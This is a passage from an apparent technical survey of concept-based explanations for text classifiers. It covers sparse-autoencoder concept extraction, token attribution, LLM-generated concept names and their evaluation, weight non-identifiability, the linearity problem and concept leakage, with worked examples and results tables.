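A reader cannot inspect 1,536 features, and many of them have nothing to do with the classes. Le Bail and colleagues therefore set aside a small block of features, $c_{\text{class}}$, with 20 in their main experiments. A second classifier, which they train jointly with the autoencoder, sees only this block. It consists of one linear layer and learns to reproduce $\hat y$, the label that the language model itself gave the text:

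$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(b + W^\top c_{\text{class}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\log q_{\hat y}$$

The joint classifier is trained to predict the model's labels, so if the model mistakes a Sports article for World news, the joint classifier's target is World. This training moves whatever helps predict those labels into the 20 features. The other features help with reconstruction during training, after which Le Bail and colleagues discard them and treat the 20 as the concepts.

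The last component deals with features that are active in too many texts. Training runs through 10 million hidden states, so the autoencoder sees each of the 120,000 AG News training articles about 83 times. Le Bail and colleagues found that under these conditions some features became active for a very large part of the data and rose and fell together. They set a target rate $\gamma$ of 0.1. In a batch of 500 texts, each feature may be active in 50 without a penalty. With $I_j$ for the 50 texts in which feature $j$ is most active, the penalty adds up its activations in all the others:

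$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} = \sum_j \sum_{i \,\notin\, I_j} |c_{i,j}|$$

The penalty pushes down the excess activations gradually instead of deleting them, because a batch may happen to contain many articles on one subject.

This setting also affects how detailed the concepts are. Each AG News topic accounts for a quarter of the articles, so a feature that stays under the 10% target can't cover a whole topic, and Sports, for example, needs at least three features. Le Bail and colleagues found features for distinct subtopics, such as one for cybersecurity and spam within Sci/Tech. The subtopics can be real patterns in the hidden states, but their number depends partly on $\gamma$, so it is weak evidence of how finely the model itself divides the news.

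The full loss combines the three components:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + 1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}}$$

The loss gives much more weight to imitating the labels than to reconstructing the hidden state accurately. A reconstruction no better than the mean hidden state would add only 0.01 to the loss, whereas guessing evenly among four classes would add 1.39. But when Le Bail and colleagues replaced Llama's hidden states with reconstructions from the selected concepts, Llama still gave the same label for 96.6% of the AG News test articles.

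### A second classifier that imitates the first

The joint classifier has a table $W$ of weights between concepts and classes, in the form that the three-column diagram needs. The joint classifier is a separate model that learned to give the same answers as the language model, so these weights describe how the imitation works rather than how the language model does. Le Bail and colleagues call it a proxy of the model's behaviour.

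If two features, such as one for match scores and one for coaches, are equally active in the same articles, the joint classifier could give them weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 without changing any prediction. Training the classifier would not show which feature the language model uses, because that training never runs the layers that turn the hidden state into a label. The classifier is also trained only on the labels the model chose, so a label the model gave a probability of 51% is treated the same as one it gave 99%.

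This differs from the simplest version of the common recipe, where a linear layer follows the cut and $\theta_k^\top v_j$ gives a weight that belongs to the classifier. In Llama, another Transformer block lies between the hidden state and the answer, and no fixed table of weights describes what that block does. An analyst can still remove a concept, rebuild the hidden state, and run the remaining layers to see whether the answer changes. Le Bail and colleagues evaluate their concepts with such ablations, which do not use the joint classifier.

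Nor does it play a part in how they assign concepts to classes. For each feature $j$ and class $k$, they divide the feature's mean activation on the texts of that class by its mean activation on all texts, and assign the feature to the class with the highest ratio:

$$r_k(j) = \frac{\text{mean of } |c_j| \text{ over texts of class } k}{\text{mean of } |c_j| \text{ over all texts}}$$

If the four topics are equally common, a feature with mean activations of 0.8 on Sports, 0.2 on World and 0.1 on each of the other two has an overall mean of 0.3. Its ratio for Sports is about 2.7, so it counts as a Sports feature. The ratio measures where the feature is active, much like the class scores that Shi and colleagues computed from attention weights, so a feature that the model ignores could have the same ratio. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) instead make the links between features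 and classes part of the autoencoder's training, though they tested this on images and used the images' given class labels.

### What the extraction costs

Leaving out the upper layers makes ClassifSAE much faster to train. Le Bail and colleagues compared its training time on AG News with that of the two other methods that train concept vectors, using the same type of GPU.

| Classifier | ClassifSAE | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept |
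|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 2 min 34 s | 9 min 10 s | 10 min 56 s |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 5 min 1 s | 23 min 39 s | 30 min 30 s |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 13 min 47 s | 32 min 47 s | 55 min 41 s |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 min 8 s | 45 min 38 s | 83 min 47 s |

ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept have to run every rebuilt hidden state through the remaining layers of the language model to get its prediction, and HI-Concept does so again with concepts removed. The earlier the analyst cuts the model, the more layers this involves. The computation ClassifSAE needs depends on the length of the hidden state and hardly at all on where the model is cut. However, ClassifSAE is somewhat less direct, since the other two methods adjust their concepts to what the language model's own layers do with them.

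All of these times are manageable for a single classifier, but the difference matters more when an analyst wants to repeat the extraction. Repeating it is useful because sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different features, according to work cited by Stępień and colleagues. Le Bail and colleagues used a single random seed for all their runs, so their results don't show how many of the 20 concepts would reappear in a second run.

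## Tracing concepts back to words and naming them

After extraction, a concept is a direction in the space of hidden states, represented by a list of 768 coordinates that a reader can't interpret. To complete the left half of the diagram, the analyst therefore works out which words activate each concept and then names it. Neither step changes the classifier, so mistakes in either don't show up in its accuracy.

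### Reading activations token by token

Some methods, including Gated Concept Adapters and most sparse autoencoders, compute a concept activation for every token. The analyst can then average a concept's activation over all occurrences of a word and report the result as the link between the two. Like attention weights, these activations are computed for a word's position in a particular text rather than for the word in general, so a strong activation at "coach" may depend on other words in the text.

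### Integrated gradients from a concept to its tokens

ClassifSAE, the sparse autoencoder of Le Bail and colleagues, works on one hidden state per text, so it gives no activations for individual tokens. They trace each concept back to its tokens with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Analysts usually apply this method to the score of a class, but Le Bail and colleagues apply it to the activation $c_j$ of a concept, as a function of the token embeddings (the vectors that the network looks up before its first layer).

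The method adds up the gradients of the activation along a straight line from a neutral baseline $e'$, such as a text whose embeddings are all zero, to the actual embeddings $e$. The attribution of token $t$ is

$$a_{t,j} = \sum_i (e_{t,i} - e'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial c_j\big(e' + s\,(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{t,i}}\, ds$$

where $i$ runs over the entries of the token's embedding and $s$ rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points on the line.

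If the activation changes without jumps, the attributions of all tokens add up to $c_j(e) - c_j(e')$. Suppose two tokens each have a one-number embedding, $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and the activation is $x_1 x_2$. The gradient for the first token is $x_2$, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. Each token therefore gets 0.5, and the two add up to the activation of 1. Using only the gradient at the actual text would give each token 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the activation.

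Feature values in ClassifSAE can jump because it sets every feature outside the ten largest to zero. If a feature enters the top ten with a value of 2 and reaches 5 at the actual text, the gradients account for only 3 of the 5. An analyst can avoid this by attributing the feature's value before the top-ten selection. The choice of baseline also affects the result, and most points on the line between the baseline and the text don't correspond to any real text. Le Bail and colleagues describe such attributions as noisy and often spread over many words, but still useful for intuition.

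### A news agency in a basketball report

One example from Le Bail and colleagues is an AG News article about Lithuania beating the United States 94–90 in Olympic basketball. It is labelled Sports, but a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters classified it as World. Two Sports concepts and one World concept from ClassifSAE were active in the article. The World concept had a high activation, and integrated gradients traced it mainly to the string "(AFP) AFP", which contains the abbreviation for the news agency Agence France-Presse. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the model had often seen this string in world news.

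This finding is useful because few analysts would think to test for a news agency in advance. It also suggests a simple fix, which is to strip agency names from the articles before training. The attributions support the link between the string and the concept. Le Bail and colleagues also claim that the concept's high activation led to the wrong label. This is plausible, but deleting the string and rerunning the classifier would test it directly. When they ran the same trace with concepts from HI-Concept, which rewards concepts for their effect on the output, they gained no meaningful insight into the error.

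### Word lists and snippets

Attributions explain one text at a time. To describe a concept across many texts, analysts usually list the words, n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) or snippets on which it activates most strongly.

Le Bail and colleagues pool up to 500 of the texts that activate a concept most and draw a word cloud from them. They size each word by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one document and rare in others. The cloud describes the texts in which the concept is active, which may differ from what activates it. For example, the cloud of a concept that responds to "(AFP)" could be full of words like "minister" and "ceasefire" because the news agency reports on those subjects.

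Snippets show the activating token in context, but they usually come from a feature's strongest activations. Kerrigan and colleagues compared strong and weak activations of the same features. One feature's strongest activations were all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones covered troops, attacks and international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to the verb "shuttled" in an unrelated story and to the aircraft carrier *Enterprise*. A reader who saw only the top snippets would name both features too narrowly.

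### SAEfarer

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer to help people find the features worth examining. Its sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, too many for anyone to read a list of snippets for each, so the tool ranks them by how the classifier behaves on the texts that activate them.

A text counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does. For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix, which counts the texts that activate it by true and predicted label. Users can then rank features by the share of these texts in which the classifier made a particular mistake, such as predicting Business when the true label is Sci/Tech. They can also rank features by overall error rate, or by how often the classifier predicts Sports when the feature is active. Kerrigan and colleagues show features for the first number in a match score, Nintendo consoles and hostages, among others.

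These rankings ignore activation strength, so a faint activation on one token counts as much as a strong one. With 8 active features per token, an article of 50 tokens can activate up to 400 features. The rankings also show only correlations with the predictions, as Kerrigan and colleagues point out.

Five PhD students who worked on interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders tried the tool, each spending 30 minutes exploring the AG News classifier. They liked the rankings and gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Their complaints are more informative about the explanations.

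Most of the problems the students had with SAEfarer concerned context. It showed the most active token with a few words on either side, and the students often wanted the whole article. When the examples for an error-prone feature looked ambiguous, the students could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. SAEfarer also lets users type in a text to see whether it activates a feature, but snippets copied without their surrounding words did not always reproduce the original activations. The students therefore had trouble testing their guesses about what a feature meant. One student said that the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool, and Kerrigan and colleagues agree that better training could reduce the number of features without a clear meaning.

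The pilot measured whether people could use the tool and what they thought of it, but not whether they understood the features correctly.

### Names written by language models

Reading snippets by hand takes too long when there are hundreds of concepts, so many researchers have a language model write the names. Ranjbar and colleagues do this for Gated Concept Adapters, whose concepts can have positive or negative activations. For each concept, they collect typical n-grams, contrasting n-grams from the opposite end of its range, and example texts. Two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each propose names, and a third chooses the final one using the same evidence. The third model votes three times, but its settings are deterministic, so the repetition adds little unless the prompts differ.

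They then audited 100 names for each of three classifiers. In three automated passes per name, an auditor saw the name and the evidence but no class labels, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. The strict criterion required at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity, while the relaxed one required at least 4 for support and 3 for coherence. A name met a criterion if its ratings did so in at least two of the three passes. In the last column, 1 means the passes always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

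| Classifier | Accepted, strict | Accepted, relaxed | Agreement on strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 65% | 69% | 0.67 |
| AG News | 68% | 76% | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments | 62% | 69% | 0.47 |
| All | 65.0% | 71.3% | – |

At the AG News rate, about three names in a diagram of ten named concepts would fail the strict criterion. Some failures are near misses, such as "Oil" for a concept whose evidence included oil prices, but also welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse. Others are plainly wrong, such as "Politics" for a concept whose evidence was mostly about sport, with n-grams like "knee" and "Champions League". In the emotion classifier, the name "Rock Beats" came from the phrase about rock, paper and scissors, which was at the wrong end of the concept's range. The other end contained words of welcome and support.

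The acceptance rates probably overstate how often the names are right. The auditor judges each name against the same packet the other models used to derive it, so the audit can detect names that don't fit their packet but not cases where the packet itself misrepresents the concept. Ranjbar and colleagues therefore treat the names only as aids for inspection.

Names can also be accurate and useless. Interpreto, the library of Poché and colleagues, covers the whole process from extracting concepts to labelling them and estimating their importance. In its AG News example, it takes 1,000 articles, groups them by the label that a DistilBERT classifier predicts, and learns 20 concepts for each class. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes the labels. The library prints five labels per class, including these:

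| Class | Printed labels |
|---|---|
| World | "Recurring topics and formal reporting language"; "Consistent focus on named entities, events, and quotations" |
| Sports | "Consistent references to sports events, players, and results" |
| Business | "Focus on comparative categories and rankings across regions" |
| Sci/Tech | "Consistent focus on environmental impacts, species, and conservation initiatives" |

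The Sci/Tech label gives some information about its class. None of the five World labels mentions war, diplomacy or government, and all five would fit almost any news article. They may well be true of the texts the labelling model saw, but they don't help a reader predict which articles the classifier will label World.

Labels can also be redundant. In another Interpreto example, which uses a text-generating model, the first ten labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". A reader cannot tell whether these are four different concepts or the same concept repeated. Poché and colleagues warn that labels can also be too specific to be useful. They add that when a concept makes no sense, the problem may be in the classifier, the extracted concepts or the labelling, and that there is no established way to tell which.

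### Checking a name on unseen texts

A better test uses texts that weren't used to write the name. Someone marks which of these texts match the name without seeing the activations, and the analyst then compares the marks with the activations. Le Bail and colleagues distinguish precision, the share of activating texts that match the name, from recall, the share of matching texts that activate the concept.

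Suppose a unit labelled "sport roles" responds to any noun for a person. In 1,000 unseen articles, 80 mention a sport role, such as coach or goalkeeper, and the unit is active in 76 of them, a recall of 95%. But it is active in 200 articles in total, so its precision is only 38%. Testing on match reports alone would not reveal this low precision. The sample therefore needs distractors, such as articles about bank managers and prime ministers, which resemble the named concept without matching it.

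Feldhus and Kopf survey automated versions of this check. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model is given the description and a text and predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Low scores are partly due to bad descriptions, but single neurons also often respond to several unrelated things that no short description would fit. High scores are hard to interpret too, because they may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at finding patterns.

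Detection is simpler because the language model only predicts whether a text would activate the concept. Other studies keep the activations as numbers and compute the AUROC, the probability that a random text matching the concept's name has a higher activation than a random text that does not match it. The AUROC is 0.5 for a name unrelated to the concept and 1 for a name that separates the texts perfectly. Computing it does not require choosing a threshold for "active".

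The choice of texts shown to the judge matters as much as the score. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model compare an explanation with a feature's activation examples one by one and rate their consistency from 1 to 5. The model is instructed to reject features whose marked words have unrelated meanings, even if the surrounding contexts look alike. This can expose a feature that mixes meanings. But all the examples activate the feature, so the check can't find texts that match the explanation but don't activate the feature.

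Measuring recall requires labels for every text that matches a concept, so Le Bail and colleagues concentrate on precision, which they estimate without naming the concepts. They compute the average similarity between the sentence embeddings of the test texts that activate a concept. For Llama on AG News, the similarity was 0.144 for ClassifSAE, 0.143 for ConceptSHAP and 0.085 for HI-Concept. A high value indicates that a concept's texts have something in common, but someone still has to check that the concept's name describes what they share.

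The unseen texts should also cover the whole range of activations. The name "nuclear weapons" would fit the strongest examples of the feature that Kerrigan and colleagues examined, but not many of the weaker ones. In a classifier with concept-class weights, weaker activations also contribute to the class scores.

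## What the weights between concepts and classes show

In the right half of the diagram, a weight of 2 between *sport roles* and Sports suggests that mentions of coaches and players push the classifier towards Sports. If the final layer is linear, the concept's activation multiplied by this weight is exactly its contribution to the Sports score. But many other sets of weights would produce the same predictions. This interpretation also relies on the concept's name, and the activation can contain information that the name doesn't cover.

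### What holds exactly

With a linear final layer, the logit $z_k = b_k + \sum_j c_j\,W_{j,k}$ is exactly a constant plus one contribution from each concept. In the coach-and-manager example, the text "coach manager" has activations of 1.5 for *sport roles* and 0.5 for *finance*, and the contributions add up to logits of 2.5 for Sports and −0.5 for Business. The contributions also give the effect of changing an activation. Setting *sport roles* to zero lowers the Sports logit by 3 and raises the Business logit by 1.5, as long as the other activations stay the same.

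Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables take part in computing the output and its scores predict the effect of changing them. It is semantically faithful if the descriptions fit the variables and the variables together account for enough of the prediction. A linear final layer ensures causal faithfulness but not semantic faithfulness. In their example, a unit named "sports" also encodes gender. The weights correctly predict what happens when the unit changes, but a reader would attribute the whole effect to sport.

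### Different weights, same predictions

Even the causal part doesn't determine a unique table of weights. The four versions of the example classifier below all give "coach manager" a 95% probability of Sports, and they agree on every other text too.

| Version | Activations | Weights for Sports | Weights for Business | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2 and −1 | −1 and 2 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
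| *Sport roles* in half-size units | 3 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 | −0.5 and 2 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| 1 added to every weight | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| Sum and difference of the concepts | 2 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |

Activations have no natural unit. Measuring *sport roles* in units half as large doubles its activation and halves its weight, which leaves the product unchanged. In the original table, the weight of *sport roles* for Sports is twice the magnitude of the weight of *finance*. In the new units the two magnitudes are equal, so ranking concepts by weight is only meaningful if their activations are on a common scale.

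Sparse autoencoders don't provide such a scale, because their features differ widely in strength. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, build small concept bottlenecks from these features, and they divide each activation by a fixed percentile of its training values before fitting any weights. *VLG-CBM* (2024), a method for image classifiers, instead standardises each concept with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ on the training set. With $\tilde c_j = (c_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$, the same logit becomes

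$$z_k = \Big(b_k + \sum_j \mu_j W_{j,k}\Big) + \sum_j \tilde c_j\,(\sigma_j W_{j,k})$$

This also changes the baseline for a contribution. If *sport roles* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an activation of 1.5 becomes 1, and the concept's weight for Sports goes from 2 to 1. Its contribution to the Sports logit drops from 3 to 1, and the remaining 2 is added to the constant. The contribution is now measured relative to an average text instead of one that mentions no sport roles.

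The softmax function causes a different ambiguity. Adding 1 to every weight raises both logits by the same amount in any given text, so the probabilities don't change. In the original table *finance* counts against Sports, and in the shifted one it has no weight for Sports at all, yet no text could tell these two classifiers apart. Both tables agree that *sport roles* favours Sports over Business by 3 per unit of activation, and that *finance* favours Business over Sports by 3. Only such differences between classes have a fixed meaning. (This doesn't apply when a classifier computes each label's probability separately, as is usual when a text can have several labels.)

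A zero in the table therefore does not prove that a concept is irrelevant to a class. Suppose a concept has weights of 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for four classes, and training penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Subtracting 0.5 from each weight gives 2.5, 0, 0 and −0.5, so the second and third classes now have the zeros instead of the fourth. This does not change the class probabilities, and it lowers the penalty from 4 to 3.

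The last version in the table replaces the two concepts with their sum and their difference. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W^\top c = (W^\top M^{-1})\,(M c)$$

so the final layer can undo any such mixing. The new table is in one respect clearer than the old one. "Manager" now has a link of 1 to the sum and 0 to the difference, and the sum has the same weight for both classes, so a reader can see at once that the word doesn't affect the choice. The case for the original concepts is that people can name them, which is not something the logits can settle. A ban on negative activations would exclude the difference, since "bank" has a value of −1 for it. Sun and colleagues remove negative activations from CB-LLM for a related reason: a negative value could mean that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

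Correlated concepts are a different problem, because different classifiers can agree on all the available texts. If a third concept, *match scores*, always had the same activation as *sport roles*, the two could split the weight of 2 for Sports in any way. Match scores could even get −8 and sport roles 10, which would make match scores appear to count heavily against Sports. Such classifiers would disagree only on an article that mentions a coach without a score. A penalty on squared weights selects the even split, while a penalty on absolute weights is the same for 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1. Ranjbar and colleagues penalise correlated concepts in Gated Concept Adapters partly to avoid spreading the same evidence over many units, but they don't claim the resulting concepts are statistically independent.

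### The linearity problem

The freedom to undo a mixing has a more serious consequence when the concept layer is itself linear. Let $P$ be the matrix that turns a hidden state $h$ into concept activations. The two layers then collapse into one:

$$c = P h, \qquad z = b + W^\top c = b + (W^\top P)\,h$$

If $P$ has as many linearly independent rows as the hidden state $h$ has dimensions, then for any linear classifier of $h$ there is a $W$ that reproduces it exactly, whatever concepts the rows represent. Fewer rows are enough if the hidden states lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

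Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) called this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* and tested it on image classifiers. They scored each image against a list of concepts with a model that embeds images and text in one space, trained a linear layer to reproduce the scores, and put a linear classifier on top. One list came from GPT-3 and suited the images. Another contained terms from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, and a third contained 2,500 random strings of letters. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the classifiers reached over 85% accuracy with both the Roman law terms and the random strings. Changing the list made almost no difference to accuracy, yet each classifier could still have produced a diagram with exact weights.

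Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how a classifier can recover the hidden state from meaningless concepts. They assume that the hidden states lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, so that $h = Us$ for some list $s$ of $m$ numbers. The concept layer applies a random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows, followed by an invertible function $\sigma$ such as tanh. Inverting $\sigma$ gives $PUs$, and the pseudoinverse of $PU$ (marked †) then gives $s$:

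$$c = \sigma(Ph) = \sigma(PUs) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h = U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}(c)$$

A flexible enough classifier can therefore rebuild the hidden state regardless of what the concepts are named. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used random directions as concepts on CIFAR-100, another image dataset, accuracy approached that of the model without a bottleneck as they added directions. Established methods with real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

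These are image studies, so their accuracies don't carry over to text. The same algebra applies, though, and it makes accuracy less informative about the concepts in many text tasks because they have few classes. Probabilities for $N$ classes depend on $N - 1$ differences between logits. If training can adjust $P$ to predict the labels, $N - 1$ units can encode all the information a linear classifier would use. AG News has four classes and so needs only three units, whereas CT-CBM has 12 concepts and CB-LLM has 216. High accuracy on AG News is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. Only the part of training that ties activations to concept labels, or to some other description of the concepts, can constrain what they mean.

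### When the concept labels are wrong

That part of training can fail too. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of images with coloured and textured shapes, for which the correct concepts are known. They compared two final classifiers on the same concept activations. One learned its weights from the data, and the other applied the correct rule from concepts to the 36 classes, for example that the concepts "red", "striped" and "square" together give the class "red striped square". The rule should classify the images correctly if each activation matches the concept it is named after.

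| Source of the concept labels | Concepts detected correctly | Accuracy with learned weights | Accuracy with the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from the model CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from the model DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
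| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With the learned weights, classification accuracy revealed none of the failures. It was still perfect with Grounding DINO's labels, while the correct rule applied to those labels did little better than guessing, which would give about 3%. The detector often missed concepts that were present, and its 85% accuracy is probably due to the many cases where "absent" was the right answer.

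The second row of the table shows covariate shift, in which the concept has the same definition in both datasets but the inputs look different. A concept layer for news might fail similarly if it learned "conflict" from novels. To estimate this risk without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish hidden states from the two datasets. The more easily it could separate them, the more errors the concept layer made on the new data, with a correlation above 0.9.

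Random label errors did little harm because they average out during training, unlike errors that depend on the input. If a labelling model assigns "boat" to every input that contains water, the concept layer learns to detect water. CB-LLM's correction step, which sets the concepts of all other classes to zero, probably causes such errors. These errors follow the class label, which the hidden states encode well, so more training texts would not remove them.

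In a related test on bird photographs, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces the concept names in VLG-CBM with phrases such as "bird pizza" but keeps the assignment of concepts to classes. In the published examples, the classifier still predicts correctly from one or two of these concepts. The assignment alone gives the labelling process each image's class, so even a nonsense phrase can become a class detector.

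### Leakage

A concept's values can be accurate when rounded and still reveal information about the label that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Suppose *sport roles* should be 1 for any text that mentions one and 0 otherwise. A match report and an article about a football club's debts both mention a coach. If the concept layer outputs 1.0 for the report and 0.8 for the debt article, both values correctly round to 1. But with a weight of 20 and a constant of −18, the difference of 0.2 is enough for the final layer to give Sports a score of 2 for the report and −2 for the debt article.

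Leakage occurs when a concept's activations contain information that the concept shouldn't. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is difficult to notice. The paper's test uses the concepts whose true values correlate least with the label. Two simple classifiers predict the label from these concepts, the first using the true values and the second using the activations. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the activations contain leaked information.

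*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond that of the best possible classifier that sees only the true concepts. By this definition, correcting a wrong activation by hand can make predictions worse, because the correction also erases the leaked information.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage on text alone, using AG News and DBpedia. They took the two measures from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). With $c_j$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat c_j$ for its activation and $y$ for the label, the first is

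$$\mathrm{CTL}_j = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_j;y) - I(c_j;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about a quantity, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that an activation gives about the label. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two activations give about each other, compared with the true values of the two concepts, divided by the geometric mean of the uncertainties about the two activations. Neither measure can fall below zero.

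All four models in the table use CLIP's text encoder. The label-free model builds partly on a design by Sun and colleagues, and Moreau and colleagues developed f-CBM themselves. In the separately trained model, the concept layer learns only from concept labels and the final layer only from true concept values.

| Model | AG News accuracy | AG News CTL | AG News ICL | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia CTL |
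|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 86.6% | 0.028 | 0.005 | 97.3% | 0.027 |
| Label-free | 91.0% | 0.212 | 0.050 | 99.2% | 0.383 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 | 0.059 | 99.3% | 0.448 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 | 0.006 | 99.2% | 0.003 |

With four equally common classes, the uncertainty about the label is 2 bits, so a CTL of 0.244 means that a typical CT-CBM activation carries about half a bit more information about the topic than the concept itself does. CT-CBM trains with a residual connection meant to absorb this extra information. CT-CBM and f-CBM share some authors. Separate training nearly eliminates leakage because the final layer never learns from the activations, but it lowers accuracy on AG News by about four points.

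These measurements depend on the concept labels, which a language model supplied. If an activation detects a concept more accurately than the noisy label does, the formula counts the improvement as leakage. Some of the 0.244 may therefore be harmless, though noise would have to be severe to explain all of it. Moreau and colleagues also trained f-CBM to reduce this measure, which partly explains its low score.

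A more independent test is to replace concept activations with their true values and see whether predictions improve. Moreau and colleagues did this on news articles with photographs. Only f-CBM became consistently more accurate as they corrected more concepts, and CT-CBM became less accurate. They also looked at the concept "athletic performance" during training. Early on, its activations differed between articles on technology, music and food, although none of these subjects has much to do with athletics. Later, the differences nearly disappeared.

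A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model predicts from its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero for one image model, far below the scores of the other models tested. That model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can predict accurately without extra information encoded in them.

### Random concepts on text

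Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nearly repeat the random-concept test on text in *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning*. Their classifier labels items that have text and links to other items, such as scientific papers connected by citations. It compares each item with a list of phrases, and a small non-linear network predicts the label from the similarities. In the test, they replaced the phrases with arbitrary numbers such as "1" and "99".

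When the list of concepts was short, the numbers did much worse than real phrases. The gap narrowed as the list grew, as expected from the algebra, because a longer list preserves more of the hidden state. When Han and colleagues changed the mix of classes between training and test data, the numbers failed at every list length. The test is informative about encoders that stay fixed while the classifier learns, as theirs did. An encoder that also learns from the labels could do well with a much shorter list of meaningless concepts.

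### Non-linear layers and sparse weights

Tapli and colleagues propose adding a non-linearity to fix the linearity problem. With a ReLU in the model, replacing good concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, so accuracy depended on the concepts again. But even with good concepts and extra training to imitate an unconstrained linear classifier, the model was less accurate than that classifier, reaching 85.5% compared with 91.3%.

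The abstract places the ReLU between the concept activations and the classifier, but the model described in the paper has it between the concept encoder's two linear layers. The encoder's second layer and the classifier can therefore still be merged into one matrix. The drop with random strings must come from information lost in the encoder, so it doesn't show that a ReLU forces a classifier to use concepts by their meaning.

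Text classifiers often have a non-linearity at this point already. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* passes its concept activations through a sigmoid, and CB-LLM uses a ReLU. Neither is a reliable barrier. A sigmoid is almost a straight line for values near zero. A ReLU loses the negative values of a unit $a$, but a wide layer may also contain a unit that computes $-a$, and a linear classifier can then recover the original from

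$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$$

Sparse weights are another common remedy. The penalty in CB-LLM combines absolute and squared weights:

$$R(W) = \alpha\,\lVert W\rVert_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2$$

The absolute part sets many weights to zero, which shortens each class's list of concepts but may not make the whole diagram much smaller. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) found that, on images, sparse weights barely reduced the number of concepts used across all classes. They also made the classifier rely too much on a single concept, which the paper countered with dropout. Stammer and colleagues reduce the overall list of concepts. They add one concept at a time, choosing the one that best explains the remaining difference from an unconstrained classifier, and stop when further concepts no longer help.

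Shorter lists of concepts are easier to check, but the concepts in them aren't necessarily easier to name. In the coach-and-manager example, the sum of the two concepts has the same weight for both classes, so a classifier can drop it. A single concept, "sport roles minus finance", with weights of 1.5 and −1.5, gives the same probabilities as the original table, and the absolute weights add up to 3 instead of 6. If training can choose the concepts as well as the weights, a sparsity penalty can lead it to choose this table over the one with two familiar concepts. The "bird pizza" examples are also sparse, with one or two concepts per prediction.

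### Penalising leakage and reporting the rest

Moreau and colleagues reduce concept-task leakage (CTL) by adding the square of its unclipped value to the training loss. Squaring also penalises activations that contain less information about the label than the true concepts do. On the news articles with photographs, this cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0%.

They also replace each weight with a curve. The score of a class becomes

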